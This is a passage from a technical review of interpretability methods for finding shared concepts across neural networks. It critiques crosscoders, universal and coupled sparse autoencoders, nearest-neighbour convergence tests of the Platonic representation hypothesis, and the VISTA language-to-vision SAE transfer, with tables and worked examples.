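A crosscoder adds the scores from all the encoders, so the benchmark can use either this summed code or the code that each encoder produces alone. Dhimoila and colleagues tested both and compared them with the other methods:

| Method | Translation | Consistency | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAE | 0.738 | 0.795 | 0.893 |
| USAE | 0.731 | 0.435 | 0.895 |
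| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.596 | 0.794 | 0.887 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.860 |

The summed code's score of 0.794 shows only how well this code supports the probes and deletions. It doesn't measure agreement between the encoders, because a probe trained on A's code gets the same input when it is moved to B's, and the transfer can't lower its accuracy.

Suppose A and B receive a photograph of a dog on grass, and the crosscoder has learned these scores:

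| | Dog latent | Grass latent |
|---|---|---|
| A's encoder | 2 | 0 |
| B's encoder | 0 | 1 |
| Summed code | 2 | 1 |

Both decoders can rebuild their activations perfectly from the code (2, 1). The loss depends only on the sum of the two encoders' codes, so training doesn't push B's encoder to detect dogs if A's already does. But used separately, the encoders give the codes (2, 0) and (0, 1), which have no active latent in common. A dog probe trained on A's code would therefore fail to detect the dog from B's code.

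The real encoders didn't divide the work this neatly, since each encoder's own code scored 0.860 on extraction and so still described its own model well. The two encoders probably represent many of the same things but at different latents, which the sum hides. A crosscoder's shared code is therefore not evidence of agreement. This result doesn't show that the three vision models lack common concepts, because SAEs trained on the same models with CoSAE's losses do agree.

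The USAE's consistency score of 0.435 is twice that of the SAEs trained with a translation loss (0.217), although both methods train for translation. The original USAE's update rule may explain the difference, because it keeps decoders from adapting to another encoder's codes and so removes one cause of duplicated directions.

CoSAE scored highest on both translation and consistency, but it led the best competitor by only 0.007 on translation and 0.001 on consistency. Its main advantage is doing well on both at once. This is partly expected, because its two pairwise losses optimise the two properties the benchmark measures, and the same researchers designed the method and the benchmark.

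### Language models and dual encoders

Dhimoila and colleagues repeated the ablation on two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on the image and text encoders of CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP model:

| Added losses | Language: translation | Language: consistency | Image–text: translation | Image–text: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.660 | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.238 |
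| Code matching | 0.232 | 0.671 | 0.000 | 0.327 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.345 |
| Distributional only | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Distributional, with 1 pair in 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.751 | 0.505 | 0.554 |

In the language models, as in the vision encoders, each loss mainly improved its own property. One pair in 1,000 was enough, and increasing the proportion to one in 10 didn't help. Distributional code matching alone reached a consistency of 0.294 without any pairs, but adding the distributional translation loss brought this back to zero.

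SAEs trained without a link on the image and text encoders of the same dual encoder had a consistency of zero. This is because the latents are numbered arbitrarily, not because the encoders lack common concepts. Linked SAEs scored lower on the image and text encoders than on the vision encoders, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the image–text version of the benchmark uses some different tests, including zero-shot classification.

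### Joining DINOv2 to a RoBERTa text encoder

In the final experiment, Dhimoila and colleagues trained a CoSAE for DINOv2 and a large version of RoBERTa on captioned images from LAION. To classify an ImageNet photograph, they encoded DINOv2's activation vector as a sparse code, decoded it with RoBERTa's dictionary and compared the result with the text vectors of the class names.

CoSAE matched the accuracy that Maniparambil and colleagues reported for small networks trained to connect separate image and text encoders. Unlike CoSAE, those networks were trained to bring matching images and captions together, which is close to what zero-shot classification requires. A sparse code with a few dozen active latents therefore carried enough information from DINOv2 to identify objects in RoBERTa's space.

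This is better evidence of common structure than any result on CLIP, because no earlier training had aligned the two encoders. But CoSAE still learned the correspondence from captions, and the test measures only translation. A network without latents did equally well, so the accuracy can't show that individual latents stand for the same concept in DINOv2 and RoBERTa.

### Human judgements of the same latents

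Real embeddings come with no list of true concepts, so Dhimoila and colleagues checked one part of the benchmark against human judgement. Eight volunteers, recruited from among colleagues and relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the ImageNet images that most activated a latent in one vision model, then chose which of two sets from another model looked more similar. One set belonged to the latent with the same number and the other to a random latent.

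All the latents supported an accurate probe in their own model (above 90%). The control latents came from SAEs trained without alignment. The others came from CoSAEs, and Dhimoila and colleagues selected them by how well their probes transferred:

| Latents | Accuracy after transfer | Chose the matching set |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 51.7% |
| CoSAE, poor transfer | Below 20% | 58.6% |
| CoSAE, good transfer | Above 90% | 66.5% |

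In a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between latents, the odds of choosing the matching set were 1.50 times as high for good transfer as for poor transfer (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81). The odds are the probability of choosing the matching set divided by the probability of choosing the other one. Against the control, the odds ratio was 2.75 (2.27 to 3.34). The benchmark's distinction therefore agrees with human judgement to some extent.

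The agreement is fairly weak, however. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the match, 66.5% correct choices would mean they recognised it in only a third of trials, even though these latents had nearly the best possible transfer scores. The latents with poor transfer also did better than the control, so a low score doesn't mean that two latents are unrelated.

The study also can't detect when a latent matches two different concepts that merely occur together. If a latent represented dogs in A and leashes in B, both sets of images would show dogs on leashes, so people would choose the matching set, and a dog probe would transfer too. Because the benchmark relies on labels, latents for things the labels don't cover, such as perspective, hardly affect its scores.

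Ognev and colleagues faced a similar problem with their USAE for language models, so they separately checked whether the same latents activate in each model, whether their activation strengths correlate, and whether they have the same meaning. All three checks gave nearly the same results on Wikipedia text that the dictionary had not been trained on. However, two latents represented the word "United", so the number of shared latents overstates the number of shared concepts. They acknowledge that they lack a single measure of alignment that doesn't depend on any part of the shared dictionary. InterVenchA has the same limitation, because all its transfer tests use the jointly trained encoders or decoders.

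## Testing whether sharing was found or produced

Suppose model A represents wheels but not roads, and model B represents roads but not wheels. Each object appears in 100 of 1,000 photographs, and 90 photographs show both:

| | Road | No road |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 90 | 10 |
| No wheel | 10 | 890 |

A shared dictionary can use one latent for both objects. A's encoder activates it on wheels, B's encoder activates it on roads, and each decoder stores its own model's direction. If the activations always have strength 1, the correlation between the two is

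$$\frac{0.09 - 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.89$$

A's code therefore explains 0.89² ≈ 79% of the variance in B's activations, even though the models share no concepts. The latent has a firing entropy of 1 and a co-fire proportion of 0.9 in both models, which is higher than for the best latents in the USAE trained on three vision encoders.

No statistic computed from these activations alone can reveal the problem, because the table would be identical if both models represented wheels and B made 20 mistakes, failing to respond to ten photographs with a wheel and responding to ten without one. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the photographs, specifically the 20 on which the codes disagree. If the latent joins wheels and roads, each of these will show one object without the other.

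### Overlap with separately trained SAEs

An SAE trained on a single model has no incentive to match any other model, so it can serve as a comparison. Thasarathan and colleagues trained one for each of their three vision encoders. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair its directions with the USAE's directions for the same encoder, and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They also looked separately at the 1,000 latents that co-fire most often:

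| Encoder | USAE latents with a match | Average similarity, all latents | Average similarity, top 1,000 co-firing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |

(The averages over all latents are the areas under their similarity curves, which should be equivalent.) Most USAE latents therefore have no close counterpart in the separate SAEs. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training reveals concepts that may not emerge when each model has its own SAE. Joint training could instead create these latents, for example by blending several of a model's own concepts into a combination that predicts the other models better.

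The overlap doesn't distinguish between these readings. An equal blend of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match, while an equal blend of five has only 0.45 with each and would look like a new concept. The wheel-and-road latent would pass the test perfectly, because its direction in A is the wheel direction that A's own SAE would find, and its direction in B is the road direction that B's own SAE would find. The test compares directions within one model, so it can't detect that the two models' directions have different meanings.

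The baseline is another problem. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the overlap with that of random vectors, none of which had a match above 0.5. This baseline is easy to beat, since two dictionaries that describe the same activations should be more similar than random vectors. A better baseline is the overlap between two SAEs that differ only in their random seed, though estimates of it vary widely. Paulo and Belrose, with a stricter test than the one used here, could match fewer than half of the latents in language models. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.16 overall but 0.92 for the most active latents.

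If the baseline is 0.16, a change of seed alone could explain all of the mismatch between the USAE and the separate SAEs, but if it is 0.92, joint training seems to have changed the most active latents considerably. Neither comparison is reliable, because the encoders and dictionary sizes differ. Training just one more SAE per encoder, with a new seed, would give the right baseline.

The higher overlap among co-firing latents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute it to the USAE's tendency to learn concepts that all the models represent well. But latents that co-fire often are also active often, and frequently active latents tend to reappear in every training run. Their overlap would therefore be higher even if they were no more universal than other latents.

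### Data with known shared and private factors

With artificial data, researchers know in advance which concepts are common. Dhimoila and colleagues generated pairs of vectors, standing for two models' activations on the same input, from 32 factors per model:

$$x^{(v)} = A_s^{(v)} s + A_p^{(v)} p^{(v)} + \varepsilon^{(v)}$$

The shared factors $s$ have the same strengths in both models, but each model has its own directions for them, given by $A_s^{(v)}$. The private factors $p^{(v)}$ are independent of the other model's, and $\varepsilon^{(v)}$ is a little noise. Four factors are active in each vector. The models share all 32 factors in one version of the data, 8 in another, and none in the third. The dictionaries always had enough latents for every shared and private factor.

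They counted a factor as recovered if some latent's activation had a correlation of at least 0.8 with it. A shared factor also had to be at the same latent index in both models. Separately, they used a statistical test to label a latent as shared if its activations in the two models were more strongly correlated than after shuffling the pairs. The last column counts the latents that passed this test without representing the same factor in both models. All values are averages over five runs:

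| Shared factors | Added losses | Self-reconstruction ($R^2$) | Private factors recovered | Shared factors recovered | Latents falsely labelled shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | None | 0.984 | – | 2.5% | 25.8 |
| All 32 | Translation | 0.978 | – | 97.5% | 0.8 |
| 8 | None | 0.994 | 100% | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| 8 | Translation | 0.847 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 1.8 |
| 8 | All four | 0.809 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 2.2 |
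| None | None | 0.994 | 100% | – | 0.2 |
| None | Translation | 0.981 | 100% | – | 0.0 |
| None | All four | 0.922 | 99.7% | – | 0.0 |

When the models had nothing in common, training for translation produced no latents that passed the test for sharing. When they shared eight factors, it recovered nearly all of them and kept nearly all the private ones. The objective therefore doesn't turn unrelated factors into shared latents, at least when there is room for both shared and private latents. However, it lowered self-reconstruction from 0.994 to 0.847 in the partly shared version, where about two latents were falsely labelled as shared, alongside about eight correct ones.

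In the first row, where the SAEs were not linked, about 26 of 32 latents had significantly correlated activations in the two models, although they represented different factors. This is probably because exactly four factors are active in each example, so the presence of one makes every other slightly less likely. With 20,000 test examples, even such a weak dependence is significant. Real concepts depend on each other much more strongly, so a significant correlation between two latents is almost no evidence that they have the same meaning.

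Code matching alone recovered only 7.5% of the shared factors when all were shared and 10% when eight were shared. In the paper's other artificial test, the same kind of loss aligned the codes almost perfectly, so its success seems to depend heavily on the data or on its weight.

Dhimoila and colleagues also changed one factor at a time in the first model's vector and translated the result to the second model. With all four training losses, the resulting change for shared factors had a cosine of only about 0.4 with the correct direction in the second model, even though the SAEs had recovered at least 95% of those factors. A latent can therefore track the right factor on ordinary inputs and still respond imprecisely to an intervention.

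Dhimoila and colleagues note that their generator doesn't cover private factors that depend on each other. Wheels and roads are such factors, so the test leaves out the case that matters most here. Joining two independent private factors brings no benefit, because neither predicts the other, but joining wheels and roads explains 79% of the variance, so a translation loss would reward it. The results are good evidence against false sharing between unrelated concepts, but not between concepts that occur together.

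### Shuffled pairs and untrained networks

Two controls could show how much apparent sharing a method produces on real encoders. The first is to train the shared dictionary on shuffled pairs, matching A's activations for one photograph with B's activations for another. Any remaining sharing must come from the method, because the paired activations no longer have information in common.

Shuffling the pairs should reduce variance explained across models to zero and co-firing to the level expected by chance. Firing entropy could stay high because it ignores the pairing. With SPARC's global selection rule, both members of a mismatched pair would still have the same selected latents. A score that hardly changes when the pairs are shuffled is a result of the method and isn't evidence about the models.

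The second control is to train the dictionary on networks with random weights. Two untrained vision encoders receive the same pixels, so their activations may both reflect brightness, colour or simple texture. Each encoder's activations could then partly predict the other's, although neither encoder has learned anything. Subtracting this baseline would show how much of the agreement between trained encoders depends on learning. Dravid and colleagues ran both controls for single neurons and found very few matches in untrained networks. However, a dictionary is fitted to all the activations together, which allows far more possible correspondences.

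Neither control would detect the wheel-and-road latent. Shuffling the pairs would remove its correlation, as it would for a concept that really is shared, and untrained models might not represent wheels or roads at all. These controls can show that sharing depends on real pairs and on learning, but not that two latents mean the same thing.

### Agreement measured without a dictionary

If models converge on common concepts, it should be possible to detect some of this without training anything to align them. Huh and colleagues did so in their 2024 work on the Platonic representation hypothesis. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, encoded the images with vision models and the captions with language models, and compared which items each model placed close together. For item $i$, let $N_k^a(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the vision model and $N_k^b(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours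 in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items of

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^a(i) \cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues scored each image by the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption, so three shared neighbours gave a score of 0.3. They found that better language models had higher scores with vision models, and took this as a sign of convergence. Computing the score requires paired images and captions but no training, so no alignment loss could have produced the result.

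In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 items are too few to test for more than coarse agreement. In a collection that small, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so a vision model and a language model pick the same vehicles for lack of alternatives. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their choices no longer agree even though both are reasonable.

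They tested this with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model, by searching for neighbours in larger and larger collections:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is ten in 15 million, but identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same modality kept stable scores as the collection grew, which rules out the possibility that the score becomes too strict for any two models when there are more candidates. Agreement between images and text was also stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of a fixed number. The two models therefore seem to agree about broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently.

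Part of the difference must come from captions, which may name a car without describing its pose. But neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced fine-grained agreement. Huh and colleagues reported that agreement improved with language model strength, but this trend levelled off for recent models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can seem more similar than they are. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated representations, because there are more chance correlations to add up. Studies also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

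Their correction shuffles the pairs many times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. At the usual 5% level, the threshold $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

for a measure with a maximum of 1. If the observed score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is only 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

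Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues had done. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity to the vision models correlated with the language models' performance. After calibration, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between all the items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. The distances between neighbours also didn't match across models.

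*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports the last point. Across 204 model pairs, calibrated agreement weakened as the test required the two models' cosine similarities for the same pair of items to match more closely. The advantage of larger vision models also became less clear.

The findings on neighbours and the sharp drop that Koepke and colleagues found are both consistent with a common coarse structure, although they seem to conflict. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so "local" agreement at that scale is agreement about broad categories. Before any test, it is therefore more plausible that a shared dictionary has a common latent for cars than one for a single make of car in one pose.

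However, it doesn't rule out the more specific latent. A nearest-neighbour score uses the whole activation vector, so it mainly reflects the features that most affect distance. DINOv2 might represent the make of a car in a few weak directions while pose determines the neighbours. A shared dictionary could find those directions even though the neighbours differ. Neighbours can also match without common concepts. In the opening example, A groups photographs by their wheels, and B groups most of the same photographs by their roads.

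### Interventions and a dictionary built from text

Editing a photograph to remove the road but keep the wheel would reveal what the wheel-and-road latent represents. The latent should stay active in both models if both represent wheels, but only in A if B represents roads. The images generated for individual USAE latents work on a similar principle.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits internal vectors instead of photographs. Its method, VISTA, uses an SAE that other researchers had trained on a language model's text activations and whose latents already have descriptions. A vision encoder turns an image into patch vectors, and a linear projector converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model can process alongside words. If a patch with a dog activates the text SAE's dog latent,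 the image and the word share a latent that was trained only on text.

Whether this shows that the concepts already matched depends on how the visual tokens came about. VISTA keeps the vision encoder, the language model and the SAE fixed, but trains the projector with the loss

$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\|SAE_l(e^l) - e^l\|^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers and captions. The second penalises the text SAE's error in reconstructing the visual tokens $e^l$ at each chosen layer $l$. Training therefore pushes the visual tokens towards vectors that the text dictionary can represent. The lay summary of *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* likewise describes VISTA as forcing image patches into the language model's vocabulary of concepts.

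The second term doesn't determine which latent a patch should activate. A projector could satisfy it by mapping patches of dogs to the latent for cars, but the language model would then describe dogs as cars and the first term would rise, so the two terms together reward the correct correspondence. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, adding the SAE term roughly tripled the matching rate, which is how often at least one of the three most active latents describes something visible in the image. This shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that images and text shared those latents beforehand.

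Kravets and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect the language model's output. In 100 photographs from MS COCO, they selected the visual tokens covering one object and either subtracted the direction of its text latent or added the direction of another object's latent. Another language model judged the new description. It gave 2 points if the change succeeded without inventing other details, 1 if it succeeded with invented details, and 0 if it failed. The average scores with Gemma 2 2B were:

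| Vision encoder | Remove: without SAE term | Remove: with SAE term | Replace: without SAE term | Replace: with SAE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Kravets and colleagues call these results causal evidence that the visual tokens lie in the space described by the text SAE. This is reasonable for DINOv2 when the projector was trained with the SAE term, since editing the latents usually had the intended effect. But when the projector was trained without the term, the same edits failed on 88 of 100 removals and 97 of 100 replacements. This difference is evidence that training produced most of the alignment, though differences in scale may exaggerate it. If the tokens are longer vectors without the SAE term, adding the same direction changes them less.

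Successful replacements and removals also have different alternative explanations. A replacement might succeed because the added direction makes the language model mention a dog whatever the original token represented. Kravets and colleagues believe their comparison with steering through text alone rules this out. A removal counts as successful when the object's name disappears from the description, which could also happen if the edit merely damaged the tokens. Of the 96 successful removals with DINOv2, 49 produced descriptions with invented details. In one example, removing a cat from a couch led the model to describe a person sitting there.

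CLIP did worse with the SAE term than without it, even though its training had already linked images to text. This is probably because editing the tokens at an object's position often missed the relevant ones. CLIP's most active tokens for an object were inside that object's bounding box only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. The results therefore don't show which encoder's concepts most closely match those of language.

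VISTA still shows that some information, such as whether a patch shows a cat, must already be easy to read from DINOv2's activations, because a linear projector can't build a complicated new concept. However, a linear projector can map any set of linearly independent directions to any targets. If the encoder has 768 dimensions, the projector has enough freedom to align MS COCO's 80 object categories with the language model's directions, even if the two models arrange those categories completely differently.

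The versions trained without the SAE term are better evidence of sharing, because no loss trained their visual tokens to fit the dictionary. In both Gemma models, the text SAE reconstructed visual tokens poorly in early layers but nearly as well as text tokens in the last layers, and the matching rate also rose. But the projector was trained so that the language model could describe images, and by the last layers the model has to prepare to output words. The agreement may therefore reflect how Gemma converts visual information into language, rather than concepts that the vision encoder and Gemma already shared.

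Without the extra term, the visual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B never came to fit the text SAE, and the matching rate stayed low in every layer. The model could still answer questions about images, so it must have used visual information that the text dictionary didn't capture.
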